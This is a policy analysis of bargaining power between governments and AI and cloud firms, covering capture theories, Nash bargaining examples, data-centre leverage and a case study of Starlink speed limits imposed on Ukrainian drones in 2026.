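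The better protection for foreign customers may be that a state damages its own interests when it cuts them off. Rolf and Schindler consider direct weaponisation an exception so far, and expect that heavy use would drive customers to other platforms. Each cut-off gives foreign governments another reason to look for alternatives, and the platform becomes less valuable to the firm and to Washington as more of them find one. A firm that resists can therefore argue that it is protecting its government's long-term power as well as its own sales, though a government worried about an immediate emergency may not be persuaded.

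### The digital military-industrial complex

The alliance between Washington and technology firms is oldest in the military. President Eisenhower warned in 1961 about a "military-industrial complex" of generals and arms manufacturers with a shared interest in military spending. Some economists now describe a digital version. An important difference is that Lockheed Martin and Raytheon depended on public demand, whereas Amazon and Microsoft earn most of their money from civilians and adapt commercial products for military use.

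These economists describe the relationship as mutual dependence. The armed forces need cloud computing, image recognition and satellite links that they can't build as well themselves. The firms get contracts, a chance to test products in wartime and diplomatic help against foreign regulators. The theory predicts that the more closely a state works with these firms, the less willing it will be to tax, regulate or break them up.

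Federal contracts with Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft grew about thirteenfold between 2008 and 2024. The Pentagon's budget for command, communications, computers and intelligence rose from $7.4 billion in 2017 to $12.8 billion in 2023, and it planned $21 billion for 2025. People also move between government and tech firms. Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA until 2014, joined Amazon's board in 2020, and Doug Beck left Apple to run the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. According to Public Seminar (2026), OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google have all revised their policies since early 2024 to normalize cooperation with the US military.

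Tan and Thelen argue that the asset-heavy cloud business, which came to sell mainly to organisations instead of consumers, inspired a "techno-nationalist alliance" between industry leaders and the state. This is plausible because companies can get electricity, permits and access to foreign markets more easily if Washington treats their growth as a national cause.

The weak point in theories of symbiosis is the claim that the benefits are mutual. Common Wealth compared figures for the 2025 fiscal year from the US government's public spending database with the firms' total revenue.

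| Company | Active Pentagon contracts | Their total value | Annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 153 | over $1.5 billion | $281.7 billion |
| Amazon | 80 | $573 million | $638 billion |
| Google (Alphabet) | 11 | $18 million | $350 billion |

Microsoft's contracts are worth about 0.5% of one year's revenue, and Amazon's less than 0.1%. Because some contracts run for several years, the annual share is even smaller. Palantir is a far smaller company but had contracts worth $1 billion.

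The public figures are too low, because much intelligence work is secret. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, has a cloud contract with Amazon worth up to $10 billion, more than 17 times the database's total for Amazon. Part of that gap may arise because the $10 billion is a maximum, while the database counts money already committed. But even adding the entire $10 billion to a single year would bring the Pentagon's share of Amazon's revenue to less than 2%, so any dependence these firms have on the US government is not mainly financial.

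In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google gave up the work. Microsoft and Amazon took over, and Google kept growing. Neither Google nor the Pentagon lost anything it couldn't replace, so they were not mutually dependent in any strict sense. By 2025 Google was openly selling to the Pentagon again, which suggests that the contracts had become more attractive, but not that the company needed them to survive.

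The prediction about regulation has been only moderately accurate. In 2024 a federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, while Google was one of the Pentagon's four main cloud suppliers. The remedies were mild and did not break up the company, but a judge chose them, and Google's small military business probably does not explain them. Washington's tariff threats against countries that tax American technology firms are better evidence that closeness to the government protects firms, though the government also has ordinary commercial reasons to defend its biggest companies.

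### Infrastructural capture and the "frenemy" account

If the firms hardly need the Pentagon's money but the Pentagon needs their systems, the partnership may become less equal over time. *Infrastructural Capture* (Späth and Molinero Junior, 2025), a paper written for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs in cooperation with the Ministry of Defence, describes how this could happen through a "privatization-dependency loop". An agency hands a task to a company that does it better, then comes to rely on the company's systems and expertise. The company uses that reliance as political leverage, which helps it win the next task.

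They distinguish privatisation from capture. A government that pays a company to store its records has privatised a function. Capture begins when the company gains power over the government's decisions. Privatisation can happen without capture, and in American history it often did. In the early twentieth century the United Fruit Company owned railways, ports and huge estates across Central America and meddled in several countries' politics, but the US government never needed the company to run government offices.

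Späth and Molinero Junior see three differences today. First, technology firms serve every part of government at once, whereas United Fruit and the oil companies dominated particular regions or industries. Second, agencies increasingly use the firms' systems to understand the world, for example to classify threats, but can't properly audit how those systems reach their answers. Third, government work now takes place inside private software, so a company can affect how a policy works without lobbying anyone. In *Tech Elites Don't Just Evade the State, They Change It*, Cofone (2026) summarises a related argument by the legal scholar Julie Cohen that the power of technology's wealthiest owners moves governance out of public law and into private infrastructure.

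The third step of the loop, from reliance to leverage, most needs evidence. A supplier has leverage only if its threat to leave or raise its price is believable, and competition can make it less so. The Pentagon splits its main cloud contract among four companies, and it removed Anthropic from its list of acceptable suppliers when the company insisted on its own terms. Common Wealth notes that Google recently gave the US government a temporary discount of 71% on some services. The discount could mean that the government has strong bargaining power, or it could be the start of the loop, since a low-priced first contract is a well-known way to make a customer dependent. The price after the discount ends will be better evidence of which explanation is right than the discount itself.

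A government may also be able to drop any one firm but still depend on them as a group. Competition between Amazon, Google and Microsoft keeps prices down, but it doesn't protect the state when all three want the same thing, such as weaker rules for cloud companies.

Rikap's account in Common Wealth allows for more conflict. She calls the US government and the technology giants "frenemies", who sometimes build up each other's power and sometimes reduce it. Both sides make concessions to keep the coalition together. Amazon agreed to a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds over claims that it had tricked people into subscribing to Prime. Google paid $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit over YouTube's suspension of Trump's account. Nvidia got permission to sell its H200 chips in China, but has to give the government 25% of the revenue. The government, in turn, accepts growing reliance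 on systems it doesn't understand.

She thinks this last drawback will matter most. A customer of a cloud service sees its output but very little of how it works. The Air Force's satellite control system, for instance, runs on a separate, secured part of Amazon's cloud. Security rules can keep outsiders away from the data, but Air Force engineers still don't learn how to build such a system. When an organisation stops doing a difficult job itself, it gradually loses the people who knew how, and then it can't judge its supplier's work or plan for a replacement. During the Cold War the government directed private firms in developing new technology, and Rikap argues that the same partnership survives with the roles reversed.

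She goes too far in concluding that a few private giants govern the United States and don't depend on the government for their business. The contract figures support this only if a firm's dependence on a state is measured by its sales to that state. Her own report describes much larger favours. In June 2026, Trump threatened the EU with 100% tariffs if it agreed on a common digital tax, and his administration has promised to expand the power grid for data centres. No other government could give these firms the same protection, and Washington could withdraw it much faster than they could find a substitute. Frontier AI firms are more exposed than the cloud giants, because most of them rent much of their computing power and have no other large business to fall back on.

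Observers disagree about which side has captured the other. Jacobin's *How Big Tech Became Part of the State* (2025) reports two opposite readings of the same events. In one, technology billionaires use their political connections to enrich themselves through the state. In the other, the Republican Party has brought the billionaires under its control, and they support Trump and pay him tribute. Nvidia's 25% payment looks like tribute, while the threatened tariffs look more like a service to the firms. Both came from the same administration, so a theory that assigns all the power to one side would have to explain away one of them.

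### Whether the state can leave

A government is in a symbiotic partnership with its AI supplier, though perhaps a bad one, if it can move its work elsewhere at a tolerable cost and before anything important fails. If it can't, the supplier has captured it and has a veto, even if the supplier has never used it. Symbiosis and capture can look identical while everyone is content, because in either case an agency runs its work on a company's servers, pays the bill and has no wish to stop.

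By this test Britain was not captured by the East India Company, although the Company had its own army and many friends in Parliament. When the government took over India in 1858, it also took over the Company's soldiers and administrators, who carried on working. William Dalrymple, a historian of the Company, compares it with today's technology giants. Common Dreams reports his view that the tools for taking apart corporate power "still exist" but governments lack the nerve to use them. But a government could break up a company and still be unable to do without it. If a court separated Amazon's cloud business from its retail business, the Air Force would still have the same supplier under a different owner.

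The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is the closest thing to a recent test of these theories, but it tested only the top layer, the AI model. The Pentagon could order Claude's removal because other firms were ready to supply models, and it could switch without giving up the Palantir software or the Amazon servers on which Claude had run.

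## How cooperation and conflict combine: a classification and a bargaining model

The Pentagon and Anthropic did business for about two years and then went to court, so a theory of how governments and AI firms deal with each other needs to cover both partnership and rivalry. A classification can sort each act by who did it and whom it helped. Bargaining theory goes further and explains why two parties that need each other fight, and which is likely to give way.

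### Four ways to change the other side's power

Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, classify dealings between states and AI firms by which side acts and whether the act strengthens or weakens the other side's power. They define power as the ability to influence, constrain or enable what the other party does. Each of the four combinations can work through political, economic or technical means.

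| Who does what | Political means | Economic means | Technical means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm weakens state | Resist censorship or regulation | Threaten to relocate | Keep a model's workings secret |
| State weakens firm | Ban foreign tools | Fines, tariffs, export controls | Withhold electricity or computing power |
| Firm strengthens state | Help with surveillance | Create jobs and growth | Make public services more efficient |
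| State strengthens firm | Write favourable rules | Pay subsidies | Give priority access to chips and energy |

They illustrate each row with one case:

- Russia used Meta's Facebook platform to interfere in the 2016 American election (firm weakens state).
- The EU passed laws on digital services, digital markets and AI (state weakens firm).
- The Chinese developer DeepSeek builds its government's censorship rules into its models (firm strengthens state).
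- The second Trump administration cut AI rules and promoted Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre plan (state strengthens firm).

The table works well as a checklist, but many acts belong in more than one row. American limits on chip exports cost Nvidia sales in China, but they also held back Chinese competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic. The later deal over Nvidia's H200 chips let the firm sell them there and gave the US government a share of the revenue. Singh and Reuel record an act's effect on the other party but not on the party that acts. A bargain, in which each side gives up one thing to get another, therefore appears as two separate entries.

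The Facebook case raises a different problem, because Russia ran the operation and Meta supplied the platform. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they can't always tell whether a firm undermines a state on purpose or merely serves as a channel for others.

They also acknowledge that they count only first-order effects. A firm that helps a government with surveillance strengthens the government at first, but the government may come to depend on the firm's technology. Omitting these later effects is a serious gap for anyone worried about infrastructural capture, since every step towards it would look like a firm strengthening the state.

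The framework also doesn't measure power. If a government fines a company and gives it a tax break in the same month, the framework lists both actions but doesn't combine them into an overall measure. Singh and Reuel suggest that later work could compare firms' revenue with GDP, but that wouldn't show which side can refuse the other's demands.

Singh and Reuel also overstate the novelty of their work. They write that earlier work tends to treat the relationship as inherently adversarial, but Rolf and Schindler had described an alliance between states and platforms two years before, and Singh and Reuel themselves cite Srivastava's research on the East India Company's long partnership with the Crown. At one point they attribute Stargate's $500 billion to the US Department of Energy, although the venture is privately financed and they label it "private-sector-led" in their own table. The case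 therefore shows Washington giving political support, a much smaller commitment than $500 billion.

### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson had offered a way to think about the size of power decades earlier. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, reduced it to one line:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A controls and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere, taking into account what B would give up to switch. Emerson left the exact formula open because he thought only evidence could settle it.

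On this definition, power belongs to a relationship, not to a person or company. Anthropic may have a lot of power over an agency that has rebuilt its work around Claude and almost none over another. Power can also go unnoticed, since it shows only when A demands something that B would rather not do.

Likewise, B's power over A depends on how much A depends on B. The difference between the two powers is one side's advantage, and their average indicates how tightly the relationship binds both sides. A government and a firm that depend heavily on each other can be evenly matched and still each have a lot of power over the other.

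Emerson identified four changes that make an unequal relationship more equal. The weaker party can want less of what the stronger party offers, find another source, give the stronger party more reason to want what it offers in return, or cut off the stronger party's alternatives. Governments can do all four with AI firms. An agency wants a model less if it keeps staff who can work without it. The Pentagon created other sources by making awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which had a ceiling of $200 million according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). Security clearances and prestigious contracts make a firm want more from the state, and a ban on foreign sales leaves it with fewer other customers.

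Emerson distinguished these changes from "cost reduction," in which the weaker party changes its values so that the demand no longer hurts. AI firms that have rewritten their policies since 2024 to allow military work may have done this. If so, they have ended one dispute without becoming less dependent, and the government can still make another demand.

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the international relations scholars Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye also distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much and how fast a party suffers from a change before it adapts. Vulnerability is how much it still suffers after it has adapted as well as it can. A foreign bank that was using Fable 5 when Anthropic switched the model off in June 2026 was sensitive, because it lost a service overnight, but it was hardly vulnerable if it could move to a competitor's model within a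 week at little cost. Vulnerability matters more for long-term power, although a week without a system can be too long in a war.

### Splitting the gains

Emerson's rule indicates who has the advantage but not how much of the gains that party will get. The mathematician John Nash proposed an answer in 1950. As Miklánek, in *Game Theory*, sets it out in lecture slides, Nash's solution is the division that makes this product as large as possible:

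(state's payoff − state's outside option) × (firm's payoff − firm's outside option)

The surplus is what the two sides can produce together beyond the sum of their outside options. If each extra unit is worth the same to whoever receives it, the product is largest when the sides split the surplus equally. Each then gets

outside option + ½ × (joint value − both outside options).

Suppose a government and an AI firm can create 100 in value by working together. Without a deal, the government could get 50 from other arrangements and the firm could get 20. The surplus from a deal is therefore 100 − 50 − 20 = 30. If they split it equally, each side gets 15 more than its outside option, which gives the government 65 and the firm 35. These numbers are illustrative.

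The government can improve its share in two ways. It can bring in a second supplier, which raises its own outside option to 70, or it can threaten to shut the firm out of other markets, which cuts the firm's outside option to 0.

| | State's outside option | Firm's outside option | Surplus | State gets | Firm gets | Total if talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 20 | 30 | 65 | 35 | 70 |
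| With a second supplier | 70 | 20 | 10 | 75 | 25 | 90 |
| With a threat | 50 | 0 | 50 | 75 | 25 | 50 |

In all three situations, both parties do better with a deal than without one, but every extra unit the government gets comes out of the firm's share. Two parties can therefore both gain from a relationship and still fight hard over its terms.

The threat and the second supplier both give the government 75 while the deal holds, but they leave it with different amounts if talks fail. With a second supplier, the two sides still have 90 between them, and the government has 70 of it. After a threat, they have only 50, all of it the government's, so the government is no better protected against a refusal than it was at the start. A government that expects to get its way may still prefer a threat, because making one usually costs less than maintaining a second supplier.

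American policy now includes both methods. In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which refers to "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The memorandum directs agencies to use commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* similarly advises countries that depend on American AI to have at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and one model with published weights as a fallback. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk is closer to the threat, because it reduced what the firm could earn elsewhere in the federal market.

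### When the equal split fails

The calculation above assumes that an outside option counts even if nobody intends to use it. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, explains why this can be wrong. Suppose an employee who earns £65,001 asks for a raise because another company has offered £65,000. The employer can safely refuse, since the employee would lose money by leaving. An outside option of this kind matters only if it beats what its holder would get by staying.

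This changes the example. If the government and the firm are equally patient and get nothing while they bargain, they split the 100 into 50 each. The government's original option of 50 is no better than that, so it has no effect. A second supplier worth 70 is better, so the government gets 70. The threat has no effect, because the firm would not have given up 50 to get 20 anyway. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested this rule on real bargainers in *An outside option experiment* and found that it performed well against the conventional formula.

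Which version applies depends on how talks might end. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) analyses bargainers who settle because they are impatient and others who settle because talks might break down. Nash's formula can fit both cases with a different fallback payoff in each. If talks can collapse against both parties' wishes, what each would be left with matters even when neither plans to leave. A court ruling, a leak or a new minister could easily wreck a deal between a government and an AI firm. Threats against a firm's other business therefore probably have some force, though less than the equal split suggests.

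Neither calculation explains why parties with a surplus to share sometimes fail to agree. Muthoo gives two reasons that fit AI contracts, one of which is commitment. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling on union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks so that they can't accept a low offer even if they want to. A party's bargaining position is stronger when backing down would hurt it more. An AI firm can strengthen its position by publishing limits that its staff and customers expect it to keep. NSPM-11 has a similar effect on the government's side, because it requires agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly limit government use, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. An official who has no authority to compromise is hard to pressure into concessions. When both sides commit themselves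 in this way, they can fail to reach a deal.

The other reason two sides may fail to agree is that one may know more than the other. A house seller knows whether the house has damp and the buyer doesn't, so the buyer may offer too little even for a sound house. Similarly, an AI firm knows more than its customer about how it trained a model. If the customer can't check the firm's assurances, it has little reason to rely on them, and the two may fail to agree on a deal for a model that would have suited them both.

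Dependence also doesn't automatically produce political concessions. *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988) argues that the less dependent party gets a concession only if trading economic benefits for it leaves both sides better off than bargaining over the economic benefits alone. Suppose the firm values a usage restriction at 15 and the Pentagon values being free of it at 10. If the firm kept the restriction and cut its price by 12, both would be better off than if it dropped the restriction and charged the original price. If the Pentagon valued being free of the restriction at 20, it could pay the firm 17 to drop it, and both would gain.

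Outside options affect who gets more of the money in either case, but they don't determine whether the restriction survives, provided that both sides are willing to trade it for money. A firm that regards a limit as a matter of conscience won't drop it for a higher price, and a government that insists on deciding how it fights won't accept the limit for a lower one. The dispute may then be impossible to settle, even if both would gain a lot from the rest of the contract.

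A two-party bargaining model also leaves out everyone else with a say. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) traces a chain from the AI model to the computing power, the application and the final user, and finds that no organisation controls all of it. Investors can withhold money, and a hospital or bank can refuse to act on an AI model's output. If the example included a cloud company, the same 100 would be divided among three parties, and the cloud company might take much of what the government thought it had won from the AI firm.

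### Investments that a party can't take back

Outside options change over time, often because of the deal itself. In one version of this, which economists call hold-up, one side makes an investment it can't recover and the other side then puts pressure on it. Oliver Williamson developed the idea, and *Going Headless?* (2026) applies it to partnerships between specialised AI companies and the larger platforms that route work to them. A company might adapt its software to one platform's formats, assign staff to the partnership and tune its product to the platform's rankings. Most of that work is worthless elsewhere, so the platform can demand better terms once it is done.

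In the example, an investment that ties the firm to one government could reduce the firm's outside option from 20 to 0. The government's share then rises from 65 to 75, as it would after a threat. Hold-up works against governments too. If an agency builds all its procedures around one model, its own outside option might fall from 50 to 30. The surplus is then 50, and the agency gets 55 instead of 65. A party that foresees this will ask for guarantees before it invests, such as a minimum contract length, notice of changes and help with the transition when the contract ends.

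The best-known study of hold-up between companies and states is Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, summarise his theory of the obsolescing bargain. A country that wants a copper mine has to offer good terms at first, because the mining company can go elsewhere. Once the company has built the mine, it can't leave without losing its investment. The government then raises taxes or demands a new contract, making the original bargain obsolete.

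Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal (2015), in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, show why both sides foresee the conflict. A country needs a foreign company's skills less as it develops, so terms that are reasonable today will look too generous in ten years. Companies therefore ask for treaties or contracts that forbid later changes, and they have a reason to influence the host country's politics by any means available. A company's attempt to capture a government can thus begin as a defence against the government's later demands for better terms.

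The evidence for the obsolescing bargain is strong for mines and oil but weaker elsewhere. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Relative bargaining power explained the terms the subsidiaries got, but it did not shift steadily towards the host governments. Where technology kept changing and production crossed borders, the bargain became obsolete very slowly, and the companies' power sometimes may have grown. Andersson adds that governments almost stopped nationalising foreign subsidiaries within about five years of the mid-1970s, when the theory predicted more seizures. Some governments may have found taxing a company easier than running it.

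### Data centres age, models change

AI relies on data centres, which are fixed assets like mines, and on a technology that changes faster than any in the factories Kobrin studied. Companies have the advantage before they build a data centre. Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long-term local prosperity* describes how site selection is often secretive and sets American states and towns against each other, which weakens their bargaining position. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers.

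Once a company has built a data center, it can't move the land, the building or the grid connection, so whoever controls the electricity has a powerful threat. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) explains that pausing a frontier training run delays a product that may bring in billions, whereas a grid operator would pay only a few thousand dollars for the pause. Such payments won't persuade a company to cut its power use, but an order to cut it would hurt. The utility also takes a risk, because it may build expensive transmission lines for a customer who changes plans two quarters later. Each side therefore hesitates to invest until the other has committed.

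Even so, a data centre gives a government less leverage over an AI firm than a copper mine gives it over a mining company. A mining company can't move the copper deposit, but an AI firm can delete its model weights from a site or move them over a network. The chips lose value within a few years, and a government that puts pressure on their owner may not get the next generation. That pressure also falls first on the hyperscalers that own most of the hardware, and only then on the AI firms that rent it. Outside the United States, the operator may also answer to another government. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres abroad, found that American companies operate a disproportionate share of them by investment value, especially those for AI. A host government can close such a site but may not be able to keep it running without the operator.

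Frequent model updates have the opposite effect, because they give the government a new reason to need the firm. Suppose that in the original example a new version raises the joint value from 100 to 120. The surplus grows to 50, and the firm's share rises from 35 to 45. If a competitor then catches up and raises the government's outside option from 50 to 70, the surplus falls to 30, the firm's share returns to 35, and the government gets 85. An update renews a firm's leverage only while the firm stays ahead of the best alternative, and with several strong competitors most of the benefit eventually goes to the customer.

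Governments can protect the copy of a model they already have. NSPM-11 bars companies from disabling, degrading or modifying, without approval, systems that the armed forces depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The ban removes the leverage a firm would get from switching a model off, but it doesn't get the government a better version. For now, fixed data centres probably give host governments leverage over the owners, while model updates give the leading AI firms leverage over governments with no good second supplier. The United States hosts data centres and has several suppliers, so it is in a much better position than a country that only has data centres.

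### Observations that separate the theories

The theories of symbiosis, rivalry and capture all allow for contracts, lobbying and occasional quarrels, so evidence of these helps little in choosing among the theories. The theories differ more clearly on what happens when circumstances change or one side says no.

| What to observe | Symbiosis | Rivalry | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good second supplier appears | Terms improve for the state and both sides usually stay | The state uses it to push the firm out | The state can't switch, even on better terms |
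| The firm imposes worse terms | The two renegotiate | The state retaliates or the firm leaves | The state accepts them |
| The state's interests call for an order that hurts the firm | The firm obeys and often gets something in return | The firm evades or defies the order | The state doesn't give the order, or soon drops it |
| The relationship ends | Both lose something they can't quickly replace | At least one side gains authority it had been contesting | A core public task fails, while the firm loses little |

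Firms' own arguments are weak evidence for capture. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents American AI companies offering the government voluntary cooperation while asking for lighter rules, and presenting themselves as vital to national security. Technology firms used similar arguments before the current AI boom. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Such arguments show what the firms wanted, but an administration that already disliked regulation might have given it to them anyway. It would be stronger evidence if a government wanted to regulate a supplier but held back because it couldn't manage without that supplier.

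Such cases are hard to find because officials rarely start disputes they expect to lose. A government could test its bargaining position without waiting for a dispute by running an important agency on its back-up supplier for a week and recording what stopped working.

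## Satellite links: Starlink and the governments that rely on it

For more than a week in October 2026, the satellite links on Ukraine's military drones failed when the drones flew above a certain speed, and Ukraine had no back-up supplier. The links come from Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and from Starshield, the version SpaceX sells to governments and armed forces. Starlink isn't an AI system, but it carries data that military AI systems need, and SpaceX has also owned a frontier AI developer since February 2026.

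### How the service works

The customer's terminal is a flat antenna that aims its beam electronically at a satellite about 550 km up. The satellite relays the signal to a ground station connected to the internet by cable, or passes it by laser to another satellite if no ground station is in range. Each satellite moves out of view within minutes, so the network keeps switching the terminal to the next one. The network checks the terminal's identity number, account and location before providing any service.

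The low orbit matters because of delay. Traditional communications satellites are 35,786 km up. A message that goes up to a satellite and down to a ground station, followed by a reply along the same route, covers the height of the orbit four times. At the speed of light, about 300,000 km a second, that takes at least

4 × 35,786 / 300,000 = 0.48 seconds for a traditional satellite, and

4 × 550 / 300,000 = 0.007 seconds for Starlink.

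A drone flying at 160 km/h covers 21 metres in 0.48 seconds, so a pilot steering by video would struggle to hit anything small. Starlink's actual delay, including the time added by equipment along the route, is usually a few hundredths of a second, during which the drone moves only a metre or two.

Pilots can also use ordinary radio, but hills and the horizon limit its range and Russian jammers can block it. AI-assisted targeting also needs a link because the software that spots vehicles in drone video often runs on a computer far from the drone, and the location then has to reach an artillery crew before the vehicle moves. Some drones can now track a target by themselves over the last few hundred metres, so they depend less on a link at the end of the flight, but commanders still need one to find and assign the target.

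SpaceX can limit the service in three ways:

- **By area.** The network divides the ground into cells, and SpaceX chooses which cells get service. Both armies lose their links if they are in the same cell.
- **By terminal.** SpaceX can allow or block individual terminals. This separates friend from enemy, but only if somebody supplies an accurate list.
- **By speed.** The network knows where a terminal is, so it can calculate how fast the terminal is moving and disconnect it above a threshold. This affects drones and spares soldiers in trenches, whichever side they are on.

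### Ukraine from 2022 to early 2026

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled many of Ukraine's satellite modems. Two days later a Ukrainian minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked Musk for Starlink, and Musk replied within hours that the service was active. SpaceX, Western governments and private donors sent terminals. The theories of symbiosis fit this stage well, since Ukraine got communications, Washington got a stronger partner, and SpaceX got to show what its network could do in a war.

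The first conflict came that September, when Ukraine wanted coverage near Crimea for a sea-drone attack on the Russian fleet. In his 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson originally wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch the coverage off. Musk replied that it had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because he didn't want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction, so the well-documented event is Musk's refusal to activate coverage, rather than a shutdown during the mission.

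Reuters reported a more serious case in July 2025. According to three people familiar with the order, Musk told an engineer in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, to cut coverage in areas including parts of the Kherson region. At least a hundred terminals reportedly lost service, and a Ukrainian attempt to encircle Russian troops stalled, though Ukraine still retook the city of Kherson that November. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters is right, this is better evidence for the rivalry theories than Crimea, because a company withdrew an existing service from an army during an attack and no government is known to have asked it to.

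SpaceX also told the Pentagon in September 2022 that it could not fund the service in Ukraine indefinitely, and in June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had signed a contract for it. By the end of 2024, US contracts also gave about 3,000 terminals in Ukraine access to Starshield. Under this hybrid control, Washington bought the service, SpaceX ran it and Ukraine used it. Ukraine now depended less on Musk's personal judgement and more on the US government's.

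In February 2025, Reuters reported that American negotiators seeking a deal on Ukraine's minerals had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink. Musk called the report false, and Ukraine kept its service. Poland paid about $50 million a year for Ukraine's terminals, but this didn't give it much influence. When its foreign minister suggested in March that Poland might need other suppliers, Musk told him to be quiet.

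In early 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine worked together to stop Russian forces from using Starlink. The Russians had acquired terminals through middlemen and begun mounting them on attack drones. SpaceX first restricted fast-moving terminals over Ukraine and then, in February, switched to a whitelist that allowed only terminals registered with the Ukrainian authorities to work. Russian units lost an important means of communication. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that Ukrainian counterattacks that month were probably exploiting the loss. The whitelist depended on both Ukraine's registrations and SpaceX's control of the network. But the episode also showed that SpaceX could disable drones based on their speed.

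### The speed limits of October 2026

On 9 October 2026, American envoys complained to Ukrainian officials about strikes on Russian oil refineries, which President Trump blamed for high energy prices before the midterm elections. A few days later, Ukrainian drones started losing their connections, with no warning to the Ukrainian military.

Ukrainian tests on 14 October found a speed limit of about 63 miles per hour on Starlink terminals, while SpaceX reportedly acknowledged a limit of 100 miles per hour, according to a letter from nine senators in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Tillis Lead Bipartisan Senators* (2026). Somebody may have confused the units, since 63 miles per hour is about 100 kilometres per hour, but no official has offered that explanation. The Ukrainian news site h.ua's *SpaceX обмежила швидкість Starlink для ЗСУ* (2026) reports that one corps lost its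 links for 10 to 20 seconds at a time at 110–120 km/h, which shouldn't happen under a limit of 100 miles per hour (160 km/h). By 15 October terminals were working at up to 160 km/h.

Even the higher limit ruled out jet-powered drones, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026). It also hampered air defence, because the Shahed drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities cruise at about 185 km/h, and an interceptor that loses its link at 160 km/h can't catch one from behind. ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence minister announced on 24 October that connections were stable above 400 km/h.

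Accounts differ on who ordered the limits. Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, and that Pentagon leaders had received a message that Starshield in Ukraine needed to be slowed. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) reports their account and a senior official's denial that the president had made any such request. The denial does not rule out a request from someone else in the White House. The White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). A malfunction might explain the outages at lower speeds, but it would not easily explain a 160 km/h cap that lasted into the following week.

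Other evidence suggests that Musk ordered the slowdown. *Ukraine's Starlink woes spur Europe to look for non-Musk alternatives* (Novelly and Demarest, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that he did. On 15 October Musk wrote that the US military, and ultimately the president, decided any limits on Starshield. On 24 October he wrote that Ukraine had broken the terms of the commercial service by using it for offensive strikes, and that SpaceX had closed this "loophole" the week before. CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service* treats the second post as an admission.

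The admission is odd because it doesn't cover the service that Ukraine had complained about. Musk still maintained that Starshield was the government's business, as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Musk Says Ukraine Violated Starlink Terms of Service*. But according to h.ua's early report, the cap applied to the Starshield package, while ordinary civilian terminals kept working normally. Musk also described the terms more loosely than they are written. He said the commercial service was limited to "civilian or defensive use", but the text that Silverman (2026) quotes in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* says that Starlink is not intended for offensive or defensive weapons. SpaceX had known for years that Ukraine put terminals on drones, so the rule alone can't explain why it acted that week.

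The secretaries of state and defence denied that the administration was involved, but Vice President Vance hinted that the administration had coordinated with Musk. Zelensky said the US government gave the instruction and SpaceX carried it out. His account fits most of the reported facts, but nobody has published the order.

If the White House gave the order, the case is a clear example of weaponised interdependence. If Musk acted alone, a private citizen restricted an army's weapons during a war, as one would expect from Bremmer's original thesis. If they coordinated, the case is closer to the fusion of state and firm that Bremmer described later. Records of messages between the White House, the Pentagon and SpaceX could show which of these happened.

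The senators asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the disruption. He declined after consulting the Pentagon's policy office, which called it a contractual matter for the Air Force and Space Force, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). This fits Srivastava's prediction that contractual hybridity leaves nobody clearly accountable. In November two Democratic senators gave Musk until the end of the month to confirm that SpaceX had kept its records, according to YAC News' *Senate Democrats demand Elon Musk preserve SpaceX records* (2026).

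Ukraine got its speeds back even though it had no other supplier to turn to. Its leverage came through American politics. Republican and Democratic senators protested, and Zelensky later thanked members of Congress, the media, the State Department and Trump. A less prominent country with fewer supporters in Washington might have waited longer.

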